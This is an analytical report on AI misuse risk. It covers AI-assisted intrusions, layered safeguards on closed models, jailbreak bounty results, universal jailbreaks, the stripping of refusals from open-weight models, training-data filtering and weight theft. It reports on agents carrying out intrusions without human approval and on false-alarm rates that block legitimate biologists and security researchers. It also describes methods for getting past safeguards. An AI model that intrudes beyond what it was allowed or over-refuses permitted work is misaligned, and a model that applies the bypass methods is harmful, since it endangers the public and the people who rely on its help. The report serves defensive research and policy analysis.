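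Nobody intended the harm in either incident, so neither counts as misuse. But both show that an agent can carry out an intrusion without a person choosing the target or approving the steps. In the campaign Anthropic uncovered, people did both. If criminals obtained equally capable agents without safeguards, they might no longer need to supervise the work so closely.

### What the records miss

What the public knows about these cases depends heavily on how investigators came across them. The table gives the basis for saying that each case involved AI.

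| Case | Attacker | Main known result | Evidence that AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | A handful of intrusions | Anthropic's records of how the group used Claude |
| Monterrey water utility | Unknown | Office network compromised; no sign of a breach in the control systems | The attacker's own files |
| Siemens controllers | Unknown | Reconnaissance and testing | Joint advisory from five US agencies |
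| Taiwanese agencies | Unknown, overseas | Personnel records stolen, according to Dream | The ministry's investigation; files that Dream has not shared |
| Korean financial firms | Unknown, possibly one person | About 100,000 records exposed | Traces on a server; CrowdStrike's analysis |
| Korean extortion group | Seven suspects | 8.2 million records stolen | Police investigation |

Anthropic could see the espionage campaign because the group was using a closed model on its service. In Monterrey and Taiwan, investigators found files that the attackers had failed to protect. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately and leaves nothing behind may never appear in such a table, or may be mistaken for a hacker who didn't use AI. The public record therefore probably contains too many careless attackers and too few who used open-weight models. It also lags behind the attacks. The Australian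 public learned of the June breach only in September.

Other errors make AI look more important than it was. Security companies win customers by describing new threats, and AI developers may welcome evidence that their models are powerful. A victim may prefer to blame an advanced AI attack rather than admit that it had not installed a patch. In the Korean bank case, the regulator listed missing updates and unmonitored systems, which explain much of the damage without any reference to AI.

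Reports can also inflate the figures they repeat. SecureWorld's headline refers to over 100 water utilities, but CISA counted internet-connected systems, and one utility may have several. The FBI's November notice described an attack through a cloud backup service. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. According to International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks*, that figure refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches.

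IBM's 2026 report on the cost of data breaches found that one in four malicious breaches at 602 organisations involved AI, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. That share was up 56% in a year, from about one in six. It does not distinguish between a criminal using AI to polish an email and AI running the whole attack. IBM also studied only organisations that knew they had suffered a breach.

Decoy systems avoid some of these problems, because the owner sees every attempt, including the failures. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoys recorded AI agents searching for credentials to commercial AI models. The agents' operators used stolen credentials to run further searches. Amazon was only moderately confident about which program was responsible, and it could not verify the agents' reports of success on other people's systems.

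## Safeguards on models that companies keep on their own servers

An attacker with a stolen credential, like those the agents on Amazon's decoys were looking for, can use someone else's account with an AI company. His requests still have to get past the developer's safeguards, because the credential doesn't give him a copy of the model. Premise 2 of the case for a halt is that such safeguards fail against determined attackers. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which has invited hundreds of people to break its defences and reported the results.

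### One request through the layers

Developers train closed models to refuse to answer questions such as how to make a virus spread more easily between people, so asking directly usually fails. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that this training changes how a model behaves without removing the underlying knowledge, so a customer may get further by rewording the question.

The reworded question also has to get past an input classifier, a separate AI program that checks each request for signs of harm. Wording that gets the model to cooperate may still trigger the classifier, which only sorts requests. If the question looks innocent, an output classifier can stop the answer while the model is writing it. Some answers look harmful only when read with the question, so Anthropic's newer exchange classifiers check the two together. Anthropic also uses probes, which check the model's internal calculations,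 rather than its words, for signs of harm. Probes add very little computation because the model has to do those calculations anyway, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model.

All these layers judge a single request or conversation. The customer might instead ask dozens of questions over several weeks, none of them alarming on its own. Account monitoring looks for patterns across everything a customer has asked, and for other warning signs such as attempts to hide a location. Staff can then restrict or ban the account, or in severe cases contact the police.

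| Layer | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines openly harmful requests | Harmful requests in harmless-looking words |
| Input classifier | A check that does not rely on the model's own refusal | Harm that appears only in the answer |
| Output classifier | A check on what the model actually writes | Answers that make sense only beside the question |
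| Exchange classifier | Question and answer together | A project spread over many conversations |
| Probe | Signs of harm in the model's internal calculations | Cases unlike those in its training data |
| Account monitoring | Behaviour over time, location, links between accounts | New accounts, and the intentions of a real scientist |

*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application in May 2026. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and the user had ties to a military research institute. Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models. In response to this and four similar cases, Anthropic banned accounts and limited other suspicious accounts to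 older, weaker models.

Anthropic does not know whether the researchers it blocked meant any harm, since work on vaccines can require the same methods, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The headline therefore goes further than the evidence. Anthropic acted because the researchers combined sensitive research with efforts to conceal it. A classifier could flag the grant application, but detecting the concealment required information about the account. The cases show that monitoring catches some people, but not what share.

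Developers have adopted some layers of safeguards more widely than others. When the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) came out, every member company's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. Only some mentioned monitoring accounts for abuse, and identity checks were still experimental or proposed.

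### How well the classifiers block attacks

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a set of written rules about what its models may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. An AI model uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, including disguised ones, and the classifiers learn from these.

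In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype safeguard by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No submitted attack got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for Anthropic to sell it.

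Later versions refuse far less and cost less to run.

| Version | Result against attacks | Harmless requests refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% of all traffic refused | High |
| Improved version, 2025 | Blocked over 95% of automated attacks, against 14% for the model alone | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
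| Production version, 2026 | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% | About 1% |

A safeguard that blocks 95% of attacks can stop fewer than 95% of attackers, because someone whose attempt fails can try again. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and let the public attack it. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total trying to make it answer eight questions it was meant to refuse. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. By the end of the week four people had, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

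Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution on a sample of the attempts on the prototype. A model with no safeguards gave a substantially harmful answer to 16% of them. The figure is low probably because participants had often changed the question so much that even a model that answered it gave them little useful information. With refusal training, the share fell only to 14%. An input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. A developer that relies on refusal training alone therefore has much weaker protection than one that also runs classifiers.

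*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the production version, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger exchange classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious weakness, a method that got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the usual detail. The method took 30 hours to find, and no tester found one that worked for all eight questions.

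This is the best result of the four designs in the paper, but it is based on very few weaknesses. The previous generation had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The new system is probably harder to break, but luck could explain the difference.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture. The saving in computing is much better established, and it matters because safeguards that need less computing are easier to require of every developer.

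A footnote in the same paper gives the strongest support for premise 2. Participants in the bounty programme for an intermediate version had also failed to find a jailbreak that worked for all the questions and gave about as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The failure of bounty participants to find a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't rule out that a more capable team would find one, and this applies to the production version too.

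### What a determined attacker gains

Real attackers would have a harder task than the testers in some ways. In the public demonstration, participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in the laboratory, where a wrong answer can waste weeks. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week and did not take the countermeasures it would take on a real service, such as investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers.

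Evading a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways of getting round the older classifiers while Claude Opus 4 answered advanced science questions unrelated to weapons. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. The gap between 49% and 32% worries them because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that do less damage to the answers.

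Other conditions favoured the defence. The prize money was small compared with what a state or a rich criminal group could spend. The bounty programme also paid out once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to look for anything better. Faults can also arise outside the classifier. In the prototype test, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let a little text through after the classifier had flagged it.

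Partial success may be of limited use to someone with a long project. The best participant in the prototype test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker who needed ten detailed answers and had an independent 60% chance of getting each one would get all ten about 0.6% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which gets all the answers at once, or has a textbook or colleague to fill the gaps. It is therefore more reassuring about an isolated novice than about a trained biologist.

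Premise 2 is true if it means that no safeguard has proved unbreakable, as Anthropic accepts. If it means that closed models offer a determined attacker no real resistance, the Anthropic results contradict it. Skilled people needed tens of hours to find a serious weakness, and on a real service they would also have had to avoid being banned during that time. That is enough to stop most amateurs, but a well-funded team could manage it.

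### The burden of false alarms

Even if classifiers wrongly block only 0.05% of harmless requests, most of the requests they block may be harmless. Suppose customers send a model a million requests, ten of which come from attackers. At that rate, classifiers that catch nine of the ten attacks also block about 500 harmless requests. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are attacks, so anyone who reviews them will spend nearly all their time on innocent people.

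The false alarms will also fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers had a more noticeable effect on harmless chemistry questions than on harmless general traffic. In the invented example, suppose biologists send 5,000 of the million requests and receive 400 of the false alarms, while security researchers send 10,000 requests and receive 100 false alarms. False alarms would then affect 8% of the biologists' requests and 1% of the security researchers'.

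| User | False alarms per request | Requests in a project | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average customer | 0.05% | 50 | 2.5% |
| Biologist | 8% | 50 | 98% |
| Security researcher using an AI agent | 1% | 300 | 95% |

The last column assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice they would cluster by subject, so a plant scientist might never see one while a virologist could hardly use the model. The security researcher's problem is different because an agent may make hundreds of requests to complete one job, and a single block partway through can spoil it.

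When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected the model's safeguards to produce many false positives for biologists in the near term. It accepted them because misuse of such a capable model in biology could be catastrophic. Silicon Canals reported that the model could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without passing the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

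Security work had similar trouble. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new cyber classifier, it warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 0.05% rate measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore a poor guide to what specialists experience with a stronger model. Developers set the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request, and they have reason to lower it, so that it blocks more requests, as the model becomes more dangerous.

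When Anthropic blocks a request, it now usually passes it to its next most capable model instead of refusing. A biologist then gets a worse answer rather than none. The user can also see the switch, which makes a mistake easier to notice and report. The Frontier Model Forum lists a more secretive option, in which the developer slows the model down for users it suspects or gives them useless answers, without telling them. That might waste an attacker's time, but a scientist who received a bad answer by mistake would have no reason to distrust it.

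Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with building frontier language models without making the restriction visible to users. After AI researchers protested, including safety experts who usually side with the company, Anthropic made the restriction visible and apologised (Fortune, 2026).

### Access for vetted users

Developers can reduce false alarms by checking who the customer is. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with its safeguards on and offers Claude Mythos 5 to approved users. Anthropic says that when a Fable user asks for help with offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware, an Opus model may answer instead. Approved biologists can apply for Mythos 5 through the company's "trusted access" programme. OpenAI similarly divides access to GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

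In the invented example, approving nine-tenths of the biologists and lifting the classifiers for them would cut false alarms among biologists from 400 to 40. It would also let the developer be stricter with everyone else. Defenders benefit too, because a security team can search for flaws using a stronger model than most attackers have access to.

Vetting users means judging the person instead of the request, and that judgement can also be wrong. A virologist at a military institute can have excellent credentials, but they do not show what the research is for. Trained scientists and well-resourced groups may gain the most from AI in biology, and they are also the applicants most likely to look respectable. Approved accounts are also more attractive targets for theft than ordinary ones.

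The approval process can shut out honest people. A researcher at a large university can point to an employer and a biosafety committee, while an independent security researcher or a scientist at a small institute abroad may have nothing comparable. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that credentials are hard to verify reliably and that checking them may create barriers for legitimate users. Continued monitoring of approved accounts would help catch impostors and account thieves, but companies would have to record their most trusted customers' most sensitive work.

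### Arguing that safeguards are enough

Until 2025, a developer could defend the release of a model by saying that it was not capable enough to be dangerous. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes how this changed within a few months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their strongest models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. They released the models anyway, and their argument has roughly this form:

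1. The model might help extremists make a biological weapon.
2. Extremists could get that help either through the developer's service or by stealing the model's weights.
3. Classifiers and other safeguards block harmful use of the service.
4. The developer's security keeps extremists from stealing the weights.
5. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

The argument fails if either step 3 or step 4 does, because a thief with the weights can ignore every classifier. The post found that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for step 3, though not a complete case. DeepMind had said almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI claimed to have filters but did not explain them, and its model answered direct requests about a chemical weapon. (The post allows that xAI may have meant its filters to be narrow.)

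The post was less satisfied with step 4. It argued that the models of the time needed the third level of RAND's five-level scale for the security of model weights, which would keep out most criminals. DeepMind claimed only the second level. Anthropic said it could keep out organised criminals, but its standard did not cover many of its own staff, and the post objected that an outsider may be able to hack an employee. These judgements are a year old and come from one critic working from public documents, but they identify a gap in the published evidence, since nobody has publicly tested whether weights can be stolen as Anthropic has tested jailbreaks.

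According to the post, misuse through a developer's service is a smaller problem than theft, partly because companies could stop offering the models widely if such misuse became serious. This is an advantage of closed models over downloadable ones, but a company would have to notice the misuse before the damage was done.

Step 5 also needs a statement of how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), part of a review by the research group SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

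Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments against a demanding standard, so a company with good classifiers and a vague document scores poorly. The documents often use phrases such as "may consider" for the most important actions, including a pause in development. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to do what it considers appropriate.

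Outsiders do check some safeguards. Anthropic says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards before and after the company changed them and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is better evidence than a company's unsupported claim, but here the company is the one reporting the result. The public would have more evidence if a government body published its own results, as AISI does for its cyber ranges.

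### When attackers can choose their provider

Strong safeguards at one company do little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* that they had found cheap universal jailbreaks for two flagship models and none for two others. They infer that someone refused by one model could try others until one complied. If every attacker did this, protection would depend only on the provider with the weakest safeguards.

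Some attackers do seek out models with weaker safeguards. The user who wanted help with the chikungunya proposal looked for a less restricted model after a refusal, and the FBI found that the criminals using AI attack programs favoured Chinese models partly because they had no observable guardrails. But the Monterrey attacker and the Chinese espionage group both used Claude, even though other models had weaker safeguards. Attackers also care about ability, so they switch to a weakly guarded model only if it is good enough for the job.

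Trying one company after another also takes time and leaves traces. A person who tries four companies may set off alarms at the first three, but at present those alarms may do little to stop him, because the fourth company may never hear of them. Anthropic says it shared its September findings with governments and other companies, and such sharing could help if it were quick and routine. A ban that every major developer honoured would hinder an attacker much more than a ban from one, but a mistaken ban would also harm an innocent scientist much more.

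A provider with weak safeguards can also lead others to lower theirs. In 2025, the frameworks of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if other developers did not adopt similar ones. OpenAI could do so only if it announced the change, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remained more protective than the rival. Such clauses make sense for each company, because its own safeguards prevent less harm when an unguarded equivalent is available. But if several companies reasoned this way at once, one careless release could weaken protection across the industry.

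As a remedy, Timm and colleagues propose a common minimum standard that would require developers to protect their models against a defined set of well-known jailbreaks, using defences that competitors have already published and deployed. A model that fails the standard would therefore have weaknesses its developer could have fixed. The standard leaves out more elaborate attacks, so meeting it would not guarantee that a model is safe.

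The proposal looks affordable. Anthropic's production classifiers add about 1% to computing costs, and Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies would find the false alarms harder to accept, because a provider that blocks fewer biologists can win customers from its competitors. Unlike a voluntary rule, one that binds every provider would remove much of the incentive to block fewer.

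If a shared standard led every company to build nearly the same classifier from the same public description, a jailbreak that worked on one might work on all of them. It would be better for the standard to specify the results that safeguards must achieve and let developers reach them in different ways.

If every closed provider obeyed the minimum standard, it would close the gap between the four flagship models in the FAR.AI test. But it would deny attackers only the abilities they could not get elsewhere, such as from a similarly capable model whose weights anyone could download.

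## Models anyone can download

An attacker who downloads a capable model no longer needs a closed provider. Premise 3 of the case for a halt is that downloadable models soon match the capabilities of closed ones. The evidence mostly supports this for cyberattacks. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. There is less evidence for biology, because those tests covered only cyber skills.

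### Why a release is final

The filters, monitoring and bans that protect a closed model depend on the developer's servers, which a downloaded copy doesn't use. A developer could publish its classifiers along with the weights, but an attacker would leave them switched off. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer also loses the chance to improve its safeguards later. Old copies of an open-weight model keep their weaknesses because the developer can't repair them all at once, as it can with a closed service.

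A downloaded model still has its training to refuse harmful requests, but the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that removing such built-in protections costs a few thousand dollars at most.

People who want a model without safeguards can often download one that someone else has already altered. Casper says that Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models that users have modified with the aim of removing all refusals. Even if the site deleted them all, the copies on private computers would still run.

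National rules have the same difficulty. A model released in one country is available in all of them, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a problem that all countries share. Its priorities include testing how dangerous a model becomes when someone retrains it for harm, and building tools to trace harmful models in circulation. Testing is useful mainly before release, while the developer can still withhold the model, and tracing tools would help investigators after an attack.

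The strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer, so a user without a server has to rent one, and the hosting company could still watch for misuse and close accounts. But the user can pick a careless host, and the hardware needed for any given ability keeps shrinking. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

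### How far behind open models are

The diffusion lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months for general ability, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

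This test is generous to open models. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index on many random resamples of the data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. The lag grows to six months if the open model's best estimate must be higher. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). On the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it was released.

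The gap in scores suggests an even longer lag. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to go from one to the other. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

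AISI measured cyber skills directly. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that require a decade of security experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results.

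AISI trusts the narrow tasks more because there are more of them. But an attacker has to get through a whole network, so the longer lag may be more relevant. AISI could not tell whether the open-weight models stalled on whole networks because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long task.

| Ability and source | Period | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
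| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber skills, AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber skills, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Recent figures put open models roughly half a year behind closed ones. It is much less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly, and Epoch's October figure for cyber skills is at the top of AISI's range. A sudden advance by closed developers also lengthens the lag until someone releases an open model that matches it.

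Some reports had suggested that hardly any lag was left. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. It cited evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep that found the model about as good as leading American ones at investigating attacks and finding flaws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. CAISI and the two evaluations could all be right, because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

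Researchers at Graphistry also suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of the two closed models, meaning that Z.ai trained it on their answers. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it is true, the lag partly depends on how well the developers of closed models protect their outputs, and halting frontier development would leave imitators with less to copy.

Low prices make up for some of the weakness. At advertised rates, a full-length run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. Extra attempts help if the failures have different causes, but they add little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

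### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Casper co-wrote the Belfer Center's October 2026 pre-mortem on a first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, an exercise that assumes the attack has happened in order to work out its likely causes in advance. The paper counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It takes these thresholds from existing frontier AI laws. This bar is far lower than Bostrom's, and an attack on a payment network could meet it without hurting anyone.

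According to the paper, such an attack would probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. Casper thinks developers can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so, by using all the available protections. Past attacks only partly fit this, since some of the best-documented attackers used Claude.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that there are credible risks within "months, or a year or two, if not now". He is less certain about biology and chemistry, where there is less open research and no major incident has happened. He mentions an attack in India whose perpetrators, he says, consulted AI models about making ricin and similar poisons, but as with the Las Vegas explosion, this does not show that the answers helped.

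He also said that open-weight models stay about six months behind, so one with the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might appear by around Christmas. Mythos 5 came out in June.

In mid-October the forecast had not yet come true, but it was on schedule. Epoch AI then ranked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, as the best open-weight model on its index of cyber ability, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Those closed models date from April at the latest, at least two months before Mythos 5. If that lag holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos 5 between early December and early January, and one would match GPT-6 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest range, in March or April 2027.

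Open models may take longer to catch up this time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will match those advances. In a joint British and American test reported by The Decoder, Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. One benchmark used 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If so, copying a model's answers may be a poor way to acquire its skill at difficult work. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not hinder them at all.

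But an open-weight model can be dangerous well before it matches Mythos 5. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim.

The same month brought so many disclosures of critical software flaws that people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, sees reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. He expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. Disclosures are ambiguous evidence, though, because defenders can start to fix a flaw once someone has reported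 it.

Casper recommends that developers of closed models filter hazardous biological research out of the training data, train the model against huge numbers of automated attacks, and monitor conversations and users. He says the training against attacks takes over a million hours of computing on AI chips. He also wants developers to accept that no model can be both as useful and as safe as possible. His aim is to make attacks rarer and easier to endure, and he doesn't expect these measures to prevent every attack. A developer of open-weight models can use only the measures applied during training, and most of those are easy to undo.

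### Removing dangerous material from training data

Filtering is harder to undo because an attacker has to teach the model material that was left out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed text related to biological threats from some of the training data. A quick filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a second program judged those documents. To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens (a couple of thousand books) of the kind of text they had removed.

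Protections that developers add after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps of this kind of retraining. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. No other protection for open-weight models comes close to lasting as long once an attacker has the weights.

The paper reports a major limitation of filtering: a filtered model can still use dangerous information given to it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against a person who does not know what to look for. A trained biologist can find the right papers and ask the model to explain them.

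The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology it had learned. The tests used questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge and did not observe people working in a laboratory. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't affect models already in circulation or new ones whose developers decline to filter. The method suits biology better than hacking, because much of the skill needed to break software is also needed to write and repair it, and a coding model without that skill would be hard to sell.

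The evidence on biological design models is less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained the model on data from 110 such viruses. It then had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not enough to stop someone from adapting such a model for harmful purposes.

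This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since the two studies tested different kinds of model in different ways. The material left out of a design model may be easier to restore, because it is a limited set of sequences rather than a whole field of scientific writing. A modest ability to recognise variants also falls far short of the ability to design a dangerous virus. But developers do not seem to hold back the riskier biological tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how freely available it was.

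### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets its capabilities immediately, without waiting for openly available models to catch up. The stolen model may even be one that its developer had decided was too dangerous to sell.

Theft would probably do less damage than an open release, at least at first. A government that stole a frontier model would have little reason to share it with terrorists, and a criminal gang would need expensive hardware to run it. But a gang could sell copies, and one careless buyer could put the weights online. No theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, which is only mildly reassuring, because a competent thief would try to leave no trace and the victim might not disclose it. The risk of theft would therefore give some support to premise 3 even if every developer stopped releasing weights.

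### Nonproliferation or resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping dangerous models away from terrorists in much the way governments restrict nuclear materials. As Toner describes this nonproliferation strategy, governments would track advanced chips to limit their spread, developers would lock down the weights of models that people could badly misuse, and technical safeguards would make those models less likely to help an attacker.

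Toner objects to the three only if they are meant to hold indefinitely, because the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling too. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

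She would use the lag to strengthen networks, medical supplies and disease monitoring. To gain time, she suggests that developers can wait before releasing the weights of a model with new dangerous abilities, and that better forecasts can show earlier which abilities are coming. In 2025 she thought that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already foreseeable, so by her reckoning the time to prepare for them had begun by then.

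She names several weak points in her own case. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and there would be no warning. Utilities might find it too hard to overhaul their security. She also doubts that defenders can rely only on having a better model than the attacker. That works to some extent in some cases, but a hospital does not become safer just because a stronger model exists.

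Measured lags of about six months make her position harder to defend than when she wrote, but they are at least as much of a problem for indefinite nonproliferation, which would have to stop a spread that is already under way. The leading open-weight models in AISI's and Epoch AI's cyber tests are Chinese, so American controls on releases would not apply to them. Chip restrictions might slow their developers and limit who can train the next frontier model, but they would not remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

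The two camps may be closer in practice than they sound. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want open releases delayed by a year or two, better protection against Chinese theft, and time for defenders to adapt. She supports such delays. The camps still disagree about whether the restrictions should ever end, and many who would keep them are at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control as about terrorists.

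Any delay would also postpone the considerable benefits of open-weight models. They offer privacy and the freedom to adapt them, and AISI points out that users can rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A security team whose work keeps setting off a closed model's classifiers has an obvious reason to use an open-weight model instead.

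Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He is right about how slowly hospitals adapt, but his conclusion that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities is easier to apply to future models than to existing ones, and hospitals will have to defend against attacks that use existing models in any case.

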